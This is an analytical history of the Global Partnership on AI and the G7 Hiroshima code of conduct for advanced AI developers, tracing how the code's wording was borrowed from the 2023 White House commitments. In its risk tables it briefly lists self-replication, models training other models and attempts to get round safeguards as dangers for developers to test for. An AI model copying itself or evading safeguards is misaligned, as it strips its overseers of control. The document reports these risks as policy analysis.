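Canada and France first proposed an "international study group" in June 2018. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it would bring together experts from government, science, industry and civil society, and it "must be able to work independently". By December the group had been named the International Panel on AI, and the Prime Minister of Canada had published its proposed mandate. The panel would carry out analysis "to guide AI policy development" and produce reports and assessments at its members' request, so it might never examine a danger that no member had asked about. The suggested themes included privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights, but not safety.

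Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest by May 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, but the United States held back. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, feared the group would be "too heavy-handed" and hamper AI development, according to Simonite's WIRED article *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020). She also expected it to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had signed. Cédric O, the French digital minister, argued that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want governments to use AI to control their populations, as China did.

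The Trump administration dropped its opposition in May 2020. Science|Business attributed the change to growing American concern that China's view of the technology would shape the world. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, also cited China in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, and said that after years of negotiation the United States was comfortable joining. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a critical history of the partnership, adds that Washington wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. It also claims that US membership led to the change of name, because the administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The new name was already in use at Biarritz, nine months before the United States joined, which makes this less likely, though France and Canada may still have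 chosen it with the Americans in mind.

By then the founders had largely met Parker's objections. President Macron had announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat, according to the launch announcement reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore. The founders' joint statement of 15 June 2020 no longer mentioned guiding AI policy development. Instead, the 15 founding members promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied projects. This change of mandate probably mattered more than the new name, because it moved the partnership away from the kind of work the IPCC does.

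### Structure and money

A council of ministers took the partnership's major decisions, and a smaller steering committee worked alongside it. The experts formed a Multistakeholder Experts Group, which met in plenary once a year and worked in four groups. A new centre in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. A centre in Paris, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo. By 2023 there were 150 experts, 56 per cent from science and 21 per cent from industry, according to the partnership's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023).

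Canada provided much of the early money. *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, a release reposted by the Montreal research institute Mila, gives the total as up to C$15 million over five years, with C$10 million from the federal government and C$5 million from Quebec. Other members could not easily add to this because, as Brookings explains, it is nearly impossible for one government to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had also implied that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover.

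By 2024 each member's annual contribution to the secretariat was EUR 54,000, according to GPAI (2024), the note that set out the terms of the merger with the OECD. If all 29 members at the time had paid, the secretariat would have received just under EUR 1.6 million a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The comparison is a little unfair because the centres had their own national funding, but only Canada, France and Japan had such centres to direct.

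### Work on generative AI before Bletchley

Inma Martinez, the chair of the experts' group, recounts in the group's annual report that the partnership's response to ChatGPT began when its American members asked for a quick analysis of how generative AI would aggravate existing problems. She called the co-chairs of the working groups together in January 2023, and they decided to hold a "town hall" meeting between experts and governments on 15 May. Governments asked about copyright, personal data, legal liability and threats to democracy, and about whether language models needed broader requirements because people could adapt them to so many uses. The experts suggested giving scientists and developers more resources to build AI, as a complement to commercial development, but this advice did not address what the newest models could do.

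A few days later the G7 launched the Hiroshima process and asked the partnership to help by "conducting practical projects". Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) quote this phrase in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* as the basis for their work. The request was in keeping with the partnership's mandate, though the G7 could have asked for an assessment of the evidence on risk instead.

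The partnership's experts came closest to the concerns of Bletchley in July 2023. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed a legal condition for releasing any new state-of-the-art foundation model, meaning a model trained on large amounts of data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The developer would first have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output, and then give the public a free tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given text. The developer could choose the method, such as watermarking the text, looking for statistical features of machine writing, or logging everything the model generated and comparing new texts against the log. Knott and colleagues thought logging would be harder to defeat by paraphrasing.

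Their precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while outside researchers studied its risks. Detectors were right about 95 per cent of the time on texts of around 200 words, but their accuracy fell as low as 74 per cent when researchers had customised the full model for a particular subject. These results give little assurance that detection would work against a determined adversary with a much better model. Knott and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the developer to show that its method worked under current conditions.

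The proposal resembles the later plans for testing frontier AI, because it would make the release of the most advanced models depend on a safety measure, but it addresses different harms. The report discusses disinformation campaigns, phishing, students who hand in machine-written essays, and people's right to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading. A detector would not stop a model from giving someone accurate help with a weapon. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers to warn about the loss of human control over AI, were among the 16 authors, but the report does not develop that argument. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the report, appeared in a journal four days before the Bletchley Declaration.

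In September the partnership's experts on work turned to generative AI's effect on jobs. In *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response*, Adamoli, Berg and colleagues (2023) drew attention to 281 million workers, nearly 9 per cent of the world's workforce, whose jobs generative AI might either automate or only assist. They objected that the survey behind the Hiroshima process covered cybersecurity and biosecurity but not employment. The objection was reasonable, but it also shows how much the partnership's interests differed from those of the British hosts, who were planning a summit on AI's most dangerous capabilities.

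### Why governments looked elsewhere

A dispute over its mandate explains better than a lack of expertise why the partnership failed to become the source of advice on frontier AI. Bengio, who later led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, had co-chaired its working group on responsible AI from the launch. According to Brookings, many experts joined believing that they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a matter for governments in bodies such as the OECD, and that the partnership should supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated, and useful results were scarce. A scientific assessment like the IPCC's is neither a policy recommendation nor a tool, so neither side was asking for one.

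Governments also did not have to endorse what the experts wrote. The detection report carries a notice that it reflects personal opinions, not necessarily those of the partnership or its members. The experts were therefore free to propose a strict rule, but no minister had to accept or reject it. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow because governments do have to take a position.

The choice of projects followed from the broad themes of 2020. OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists the group's publications, which before 2023 dealt with climate change, biodiversity, pandemics, drug discovery, the environmental footprint of computing and the algorithms that select posts on social media. None of the titles concerns the capabilities of large language models. GPAI (2025) describes the group on innovation and commercialisation as paying special attention to small and medium-sized firms,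 which were not the companies training frontier models.

Meanwhile the OECD's own network of experts had become a competitor. In May 2023, the month of the partnership's town hall, the network discussed the "controlled release of high-impact generative AI models and applications", according to the OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023). Governments could therefore get advice on releasing such models from the OECD, which also hosted the partnership's secretariat.

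Money and membership seem to have mattered less. The shortage of funds slowed the partnership, but the experts who wrote the interim Bletchley report also had limited time and resources. China's absence meant that the partnership could not be used to agree on the facts with Beijing, but it could still advise its members. Even among members, confidence was limited. Adamoli and colleagues noted that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, suggested in September 2023 that the world needed a body like the IPCC for AI. The EU had belonged to the partnership for three years, so she evidently did not think it filled that role.

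Martinez defended the experts' record in their annual report. She wrote that they had noticed the rise of generative models in 2022, and that some of their projects already dealt with concerns on the G7's list when the leaders met in Hiroshima. The experts presented their responses in Kyoto in October 2023. She also claimed that governments had incorporated some of the work into executive orders and directives. This is hard to check from the report. According to the report, the experts delivered 18 projects in 2023, but Martinez also refers to 18 solutions "in our pipeline", so it is unclear how much was finished.

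A stronger defence is that governments had asked for practical projects, so it is unfair to blame the experts for not writing a scientific assessment. The partnership also succeeded diplomatically, nearly doubling its membership in four years. Brookings, though critical of the partnership, calls this growth impressive at a time when international cooperation was under strain. Argentina, Brazil and Senegal were among the new members, but the growth did not make the experts' task any clearer.

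### The Bletchley report and the United Nations panel

The British government avoided several of these problems by asking for one report on one subject. With the support of the countries at Bletchley, it commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI. The review has been published as the International AI Safety Report since January 2025. Bengio presented an interim version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. His foreword in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes the interim version as the work of many experts over six months. The table, based mostly on the account by Pouget and colleagues, compares this arrangement with the partnership before its merger and with the IPCC.

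| | IPCC | Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024 | Interim Bletchley report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Four broad themes in the development and use of AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks |
| Authors | Scientists in thematic working groups | Experts working on separate projects | A group of writers under a chair with full editorial control |
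| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Did not have to approve the experts' reports | Representatives of 30 countries could comment and dissent |
| Time | Usually five to seven years | Yearly work plans | Six months |

The report had its own weaknesses. Britain set the procedures alone, and most of the countries involved were rich. The report used only published sources, although companies keep much of the latest information about their models private. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, calling the general tone "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues nevertheless considered the interim version the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks. It was produced in six months, which would not have been possible under the IPCC's procedure, and the partnership had produced nothing comparable in nearly four years.

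In 2024, drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, proposed another scientific panel. Pouget and colleagues doubted that one organisation could be fast, scientifically independent and acceptable to every government. They recommended that the UN involve its member states closely, as the IPCC does, and report on a wide range of AI issues over several years. They also recommended that a separate body continue the yearly report on advanced AI, and considered the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as possible hosts.

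The UN's main difficulty was deciding how much say to give governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if necessary, which would prevent any single country from vetoing a finding. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as the partnership's experts do, but the UN, unlike the partnership, includes China.

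### The merger with the OECD

The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the partnership's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, when interest in AI was high. GPAI records that its members failed to negotiate a replacement that year. They extended the arrangement by six months and asked for proposals from a working group, which offered a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a full merger with the OECD's work on AI. The executive council chose the merger in March 2024 and approved the details on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to object in writing, and the old arrangement expired on 30 June.

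The merged body kept the partnership's name. It brought together all members of the OECD and the old partnership, 44 countries and the European Union, on an equal footing. The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat, and members that do not contribute to that budget pay EUR 20,000 a year. The Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres still depend on national funding. A plenary of all members must now approve reports by consensus before they appear under the partnership's own name. Experts can publish other work under a related label after members have had three weeks to comment.

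The merger gave governments a stake in the findings, which they had lacked before, but somewhat reduced the experts' freedom. A proposal as strict as the 2023 detection rule would now need every member's agreement before the partnership could publish it officially.

The experts did most of their work on the safety of advanced AI after Bletchley. The SAFE project grew out of the 2023 town hall and entered the work plan for 2024. Cortés and colleagues published its report in June 2025. The report covers testing of models by national AI safety institutes, deliberate attempts to make models fail, and mechanisms for shutting down high-risk systems. It cites the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul as part of its framework, so the partnership was following the summits on these subjects. The members did not approve the report, because the experts had planned it before the merger.

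In 2026 the partnership has more than 500 experts, according to *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Its newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February. At a meeting in New Delhi that month, ministers discussed data on computing capacity and investment, a policy toolkit, AI in agriculture, and the framework through which companies report on the Hiroshima code. GPAI (2026) also lists continued analysis of AI agents among the priorities, but does not list a regular scientific assessment of frontier risk.

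## Advanced AI systems: the G7 Hiroshima process and its code of conduct

When the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima process on 20 May 2023, they told ministers to hold talks on generative AI by the end of the year, through a working group and in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. According to their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces, the talks "could include" governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Most of these topics concern what people do with the text and pictures that a model produces. On 30 October the leaders welcomed a code of conduct under which developers should also check whether a model could help someone acquire a nuclear weapon or could copy itself. The communiqué's wording allowed ministers to add such topics, but the additions came largely from a text that the White House had published in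 July.

### What worried G7 governments

The leaders had also asked for an early survey of the opportunities and risks. The OECD secretariat sent the G7 members a questionnaire and wrote up the answers in July and August. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of the year, along with a short history of generative AI. Since the respondents were governments, the results are evidence of what officials worried about, not of how likely each harm was.

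The governments surveyed ranked disinformation as their top concern, followed by copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination, according to a speaker in Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca). The G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 7 September gives a similar list of key concerns from the OECD report: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety", a term the ministers did not explain. Adamoli and colleagues complained that the survey behind the process covered biosecurity but not jobs, so governments could have ranked biosecurity near the top but evidently did not.

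On 31 May, as part of its response to the G7's request, the OECD held an expert meeting on the controlled release of generative models. *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), the OECD's summary, reports that the three co-chairs and 14 other experts discussed giving regulators, researchers and auditors access to a model before its release. Some argued that companies should not be left to test their own systems in isolation. One written contribution suggested that regulators could require developers to evaluate their systems for "dangerous capabilities and alignment", because the possible harm was too great to rely on voluntary compliance. Another contributor warned regulators not to let "panic" over AI displace an open and flexible regime. The summary does not attribute any of these views, and the ministers' September statement does not mention dangerous capabilities. The idea of testing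 for such capabilities was therefore present inside the OECD before the White House published its list, but the G7 did not take its wording from the OECD.

### A transatlantic plan for a code

The plan for a code that companies would sign also came from outside the G7 working group. On the day of the OECD meeting, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the EU and the United States were drafting one. She was speaking at the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of EU and US officials. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) describes the aim as non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other requirements for AI developers. The two sides would present the code to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal and then encourage companies to sign. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary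 AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that Vestager expected a draft within weeks. The two sides were in a hurry because the EU's own AI rules would not take effect for up to three years, and the code was to fill the gap.

*Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023), a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the Hiroshima principles and code as "based on EU and US drafts". The plural "drafts" suggests that the EU and the US each brought their own text. The US contribution is much easier to identify because the White House had published most of it.

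### The White House commitments

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight promises on safety, security and trust in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations and said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The companies intended their promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

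The first commitment, on red-teaming, is the most detailed. The companies promised testing by their own staff and by outsiders, including independent experts in the relevant fields, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the red-teaming promise did not cover GPT-4. It also did not cover any model, however powerful, that a company used only internally.

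Under the same commitment, the companies would give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Some of these had already appeared in the GPT-4 system card, a document in which OpenAI described the model's risks in March 2023. The card's list of safety challenges, which Malgieri and Kamath reproduce, includes weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviours", as well as disinformation, privacy and effects on employment. Governments were therefore not the first to draw up such a list, though the overlap doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the American one.

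### From eight commitments to eleven actions

The G7 digital ministers agreed ten draft principles for developers at an online meeting on 7 September. The meeting lasted one hour, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023) ("Outline of the Ministerial Meeting on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process"), so officials must have settled the wording beforehand. The outline describes the ministers' statement as an interim result and the ten principles as a skeleton for a code. By then the ministers regarded a code for developers as one of the most urgent tasks for "global society".

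The table sets the headings of the July commitments beside the September draft and the final code.

| White House commitments, 21 July | G7 draft principles, 7 September | Hiroshima code, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | 1. Safety measures, and attention to societal risks, before deployment | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2. Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment | 2. Adds incidents and patterns of misuse |
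| 6. Publicly report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | 3. The same phrase | 3. The same phrase |
| 2. "Work toward information sharing" among companies and governments | 4. Adds civil society and academia | 4. Adds the reporting of incidents |
| No separate commitment | 5. Develop and disclose risk management plans and governance policies | 5. Adds "grounded in a risk-based approach" |
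| 3. "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | 6. "Invest in robust security controls", including these two | 6. Adds physical security |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and pictures | 7. Covers all AI-generated content | 7. Adds "where technically feasible" |
| 7. "Prioritize research" on societal risks | 8. Adds environmental and safety risks, and investment in mitigation | 8. Replaces environmental risks with security risks |
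| 8. Frontier AI for "society's greatest challenges" | 9. Advanced AI for "the world's greatest challenges" | 9. The same |
| No separate commitment | 10. International technical standards | 10. The same, with adoption "where appropriate" |
| No separate commitment | None | 11. Data quality, personal data and intellectual property |

Eight of the ten draft principles have a counterpart in the White House text. Some of the resemblances could be accidental, since anyone writing rules for developers would mention cybersecurity. The phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" is less likely to be, because it is part of a run of nine identical words, and Peacock and colleagues needed a run of only five to identify borrowing in trade agreements. The OECD Recommendation contains no similar phrase.

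Most of the code's headings came from Washington, but the other three have earlier sources. The Recommendation already covered risk management and technical standards, and intellectual property was on the leaders' list in May. The G7 describes the code as building "on the existing OECD AI Principles", which is fair for these subjects.

### A week of consultation

On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on the draft principles, which G7 ministers had agreed for this purpose (European Commission, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, 2023). Respondents had until 20 October, according to the law firm Covington (2023). They could rate the importance of each principle, suggest missing ones and comment on how to monitor compliance (European Commission, *Survey on the Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). The Commission told them the survey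 would not affect the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the deadline and also pointed out, in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (Shrishak, 2023), that people harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. The final code did not change this. CERRE used the survey to ask the G7 to adopt the AI Act's "risk-based approach", in which more dangerous uses carry greater obligations. The phrase appears in action 5 of the code but not in the corresponding September principle. CERRE's submission may not be the reason, since the EU, whose AI Act is built on the idea, was itself negotiating the text.

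The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* described the principles as "informed by the results of a stakeholder survey". Officials had ten days between when the survey closed and publication, which was enough time to correct a phrase or add a topic, but hardly enough to renegotiate a text among seven governments and the EU.

### How weapons and self-replication entered the code

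The September draft mentioned neither weapons nor self-replication. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* includes both in the detailed text under action 1, which had to spell out what developers should test for and used the American list of risks that was already available.

| Risk | White House commitments | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
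| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks"; systems may "lower barriers to entry" | Adds nuclear risks, and barriers "for non-state actors" |
| Cyber | Systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "Offensive" capabilities; "enable" replaces "aid" |
| Tool use | "system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems | Moved under health and safety; adds interference with critical infrastructure |
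| Self-replication | Models may "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "or training other models" |
| Society | "bias and discrimination" | Adds privacy, breaches of law, disinformation, and threats to democracy and human rights |
| Chain reactions | None | One event may set off others and harm a whole city or community |

Copying is the only credible explanation for two runs of identical words. The item on cyber capabilities contains a run of 27, including a reminder that such abilities may have "useful defensive applications", and action 6 contains a run of 20 on programmes to detect insider threats.

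Even without the dates, small errors in the G7 code would show that the White House text came first. The White House text has "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", but the code has "design acquisition", without the comma, which makes no sense in context. The code also refers to "Organizations making these commitments", although it is voluntary guidance and nobody had made any commitments under it when it appeared. That wording comes from the American document's "Companies making this commitment". Elsewhere, the White House had called for research on making AI systems more robust against misuse, which became "robustness and trustworthiness of advanced AI systems against misuse" in the code. It is hard to see how a system could be trustworthy against misuse. Someone seems to have added the OECD's favourite term to an American sentence without checking that it fit.

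The paragraphs above the list draw more on the OECD's work. Testing should help ensure that systems are trustworthy, safe and secure "throughout their entire lifecycle so that they do not pose unreasonable risks", and developers should be able to trace "datasets, processes, and decisions". Both ideas, and much of the wording, come from principle 1.4 of the OECD Recommendation. The G7 changed "unreasonable safety risk" to "unreasonable risks", which widens the standard but leaves it just as vague. Action 1 therefore combines the OECD's general duty of safety with an American list of dangers. The list gives developers specific dangers to look for, which the 2019 Recommendation did not.

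The United States may also have proposed some of the code's additions to the American list from July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the G7 published the code. The order's definition of powerful "dual-use" models, which Malgieri and Kamath quote, covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and "offensive cyber operations". The words "nuclear" and "offensive" appear in the code but not in the July list. US officials probably updated the two texts together, although both terms are standard in security policy and another government could have proposed them.

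The phrase "training other models" is harder to interpret. Read alongside self-replication, it suggests a worry that models might create successors without human supervision. Read literally, it also covers the ordinary practice of using a large model's output to train a smaller one, which may be harmless. The item on chain reactions concerns events whose effects could reach "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It has no counterpart in the White House text, and its origin is unclear. It describes how far harm might spread but not how a model would cause it, so it would be hard to test experimentally.

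The G7 code also covers more models than the companies' White House commitments, but it imposes a weaker duty to attend to the listed risks. It is not limited to models beyond GPT-4. Testing should take place at several points in the lifecycle, "in particular before deployment", so a model that never leaves the company is not automatically exempt. The companies had promised to give the listed risks "significant attention", whereas under the code organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

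### What the eleven actions ask of developers

The code's headings are all imperatives, such as "take", "identify", "report" and "invest". Most sentences in the text below them use "should", as the OECD principles do, but some use the stronger "commit" and others the weaker "are encouraged to". Qualifiers like "as appropriate" appear throughout.

Actions 1 and 2 cover testing and the period after release. Besides running the tests described above, with independent outsiders among the testers, developers "should" document them and "should seek to" keep records that make a system traceable. They "commit" to working with others to mitigate the listed risks. After release, they "should" monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, as appropriate to the level of risk. They are only "encouraged to consider" paying outsiders who find flaws. As examples, the code lists the same "bounty systems,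 contests, or prizes" that the seven American companies had already committed to setting up.

Under action 3, developers should publish transparency reports on all significant new releases, with details of their safety evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red-teaming. At the White House the companies had promised to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Action 3 has no such exception, although a developer could still argue that a detailed account of a model's capabilities involving pathogens would not be "appropriate". Under action 4, developers should share information on risks with one another and, where appropriate, with public authorities. This includes information on unintended dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Reporting "should safeguard intellectual property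 rights", which gives companies another ground for withholding information.

Actions 5 and 6 concern a developer's internal organisation. Developers "should" have policies for managing risk and train their staff in them, and they "are expected to" disclose their governance policies, a verb that no other action uses. Security measures "may include" protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. A few lines later, however, organisations "should" keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access. The White House version applied only to "proprietary and unreleased" weights. The G7 left out this limit in most of action 6, so it is unclear how the action applies to a developer that publishes its weights on purpose. The stated aim of preventing "unsanctioned release" suggests that deliberate release is allowed.

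Action 7 covers watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, and is worded mostly with "should". In action 8, organisations "commit" to research on safety and to investing in tools that reduce risk, with examples ranging from protecting children to avoiding disinformation. They are "encouraged" to share the results. Action 9 covers the use of AI for problems such as climate change, health and education. It says developers "should" practise "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI", a phrase close to the OECD's title for its five principles.

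Nearly everything in action 10, on technical standards, and action 11, on data, is only "encouraged". Developers are encouraged to manage the quality of their training data and to respect privacy and copyright. The only "should" in action 11 concerns complying with the law, which is already mandatory. Copyright ranked second among the governments' concerns, yet "encouraged" is the weakest verb in the code. Self-replication was not among the May topics, but it comes under a "commit". Differences in national law probably explain this. Malgieri and Kamath explain that rights holders in the EU can opt out of commercial data mining, that American courts apply fair use, and that Japanese law protects the use of copyrighted works for machine learning. A firm rule on copyright would have forced at least one government to change its position, whereas no G7 country had a law on self-replicating models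 that the code could contradict.

The preamble comes closest to a prohibition. Organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that weaken democratic values, seriously harm people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The code calls this "not acceptable". The White House document had no equivalent provision. In principle, the G7 provision would oblige a developer to abandon a model that it could not make safe, but the code sets no measure of substantial risk and appoints nobody to decide when a model poses one.

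### Which systems are advanced

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI, and refers to them all as "advanced AI systems". This definition is nearly circular. The G7 did not say whether "advanced" refers to general ability, particular skills or the computing power used in training, or how far behind the most advanced system another system may be and still count.

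Suppose that in November 2023 a small company trained a language model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It was clearly weaker than GPT-4 at most tasks, but the company then trained it further on chemistry papers until it was better than GPT-4 at planning the synthesis of toxic compounds. The White House commitments on red-teaming would not have covered it, even if the company had signed them, because it was not more powerful "overall". The model could have met the definition of a dual-use model in Biden's executive order, which, as Malgieri and Kamath quote it, refers to tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. But the order also had a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, and a small company's model would have fallen far below it. A draft of the EU's AI Act used the same threshold at the time,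 but the final Act lowered it to 10^25.

The company could argue either way about whether the Hiroshima code covered its model. The model was not among the most advanced foundation models in general ability, but it was perhaps the most advanced generative system for chemistry. Help with chemical weapons is the first risk on the G7's list, so the code's purpose favours including the model, though its wording does not settle the matter. At Bletchley, governments dealt with such cases by including some narrow models in their definition of frontier AI.

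GPT-4 was among the most advanced systems of October 2023 but is far from that today. If "most advanced" means most advanced at present, the code stopped applying to GPT-4 at some point, though the model had become no safer. The White House, by contrast, named specific models, so its baseline stayed at the level of July 2023 and the number of models above it could only grow. A standard that moves with the technology saves the G7 from revising a number every year, which Malgieri and Kamath warn a fixed technical threshold would require. However, it also leaves developers close to the line to decide for themselves whether the code applies to them.

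### The policy framework of December 2023

According to the G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 1 December, the wider framework that the leaders had ordered has four parts: the OECD's report on the questionnaire, a set of guiding principles, the code, and joint projects with the OECD, the Global Partnership and UNESCO. Most of the projects were to deal with disinformation and trust in generative AI, concerns that the May communiqué had already raised.

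The main change was a version of the principles for "all AI actors", in the OECD's broad sense. The eleven principles, which have almost the same headings as the code, would now also apply to companies that deploy or use advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms". The ministers acknowledged that only developers could carry out some of them. They added a twelfth principle, under which all actors should look for opportunities to improve digital literacy, including knowledge of how AI can worsen disinformation, and are encouraged to share information about new risks. They also stated that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt. A hospital that downloads a model should therefore follow the relevant principles, but it has to work out for itself which ones those are.

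The ministers called the result "the first successful international framework" of its kind and proof that democracies could act quickly. The process was quick, but calling it successful was premature one month after the code's publication, when there had been almost no time to apply it. The work plan for 2024, under Italy's presidency, consisted mainly of persuading more governments to support the texts and more organisations to commit to the code, and setting up a website to list them. The ministers also planned to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, which led to a reporting framework that, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, opened in February 2025.

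### Common ground between different legal systems

The argument for the code begins with how little the G7 members' laws had in common. Malgieri and Kamath classify the EU's approach in late 2023 as prescriptive and risk-based. They describe the American approach as voluntary and industry-led, with rules for government purchases, and the Japanese approach as voluntary and collaborative, with no plans for a statute on generative AI. A treaty would have required at least one of them to change its approach. Under the code, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", so the EU could turn an action into law while Japan relied on persuasion. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with the AI guidance of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which also leaves national laws in force while encouraging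 compatible rules.

This could help a developer working in several countries. If it tests a model for the listed risks and documents the results once, it may be able to show the same file to a European regulator and an American customer. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked in the title of its *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) whether the code could be "a common thread" in a patchwork of national rules. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the code as more specific than most statements of AI principles about who should act and what they should do. It is more specific than the OECD principles, which address everyone from a bank to a model's developer.

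But one file is enough only if the authorities accept the same evidence, and the code does not specify how to run a test or what counts as passing. To address this gap, Malgieri and Kamath proposed common technical standards and a system of "AI adequacy", modelled on the EU's practice of recognising foreign data protection rules as good enough. Without such measures, two governments can both follow action 1 and still demand different tests. For the moment, the code gave them a shared list of subjects, which was more than they had in May.

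### Had the companies already promised as much?

The seven companies that had made commitments to the White House found little new in the code, having already agreed to red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, public reports and research. Several verbs in the G7 code are weaker than those in the companies' own commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that Canada also drew up a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in 2023, with commitments on safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness, among others. The same study notes that companies had not signed the Hiroshima code in the way they had signed some national commitments. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, concedes in its *AI for Good* report that the Hiroshima code's flexibility makes it depend heavily on companies' willingness.

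*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) examined the companies that had signed a later set of safety commitments, from the 2024 Seoul summit. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, but according to the study none had explicitly endorsed the Hiroshima code. This is slightly overstated, since *Securing the Future of GenAI* quotes a statement of November 2023 in which Anthropic "supports the G7 Code of Conduct" and expects it to inform its practices "alongside the White House Commitments". In December the G7 ministers also welcomed unnamed organisations that had issued statements of support. But such a statement requires very little of a company, especially one that has already accepted most of the code's contents.

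The code extended to developers that had made no promise to the White House, such as those in France or Japan and universities with large models of their own. The G7 addressed it to academia and the public sector as well as to companies, and gave them the same list of dangers as the American firms. Even for those firms, the code extended testing to existing and unreleased models, and added data protection, copyright and incident reporting. Neither the code nor the White House commitments were enforceable.

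## Where the wording of the Bletchley Declaration came from

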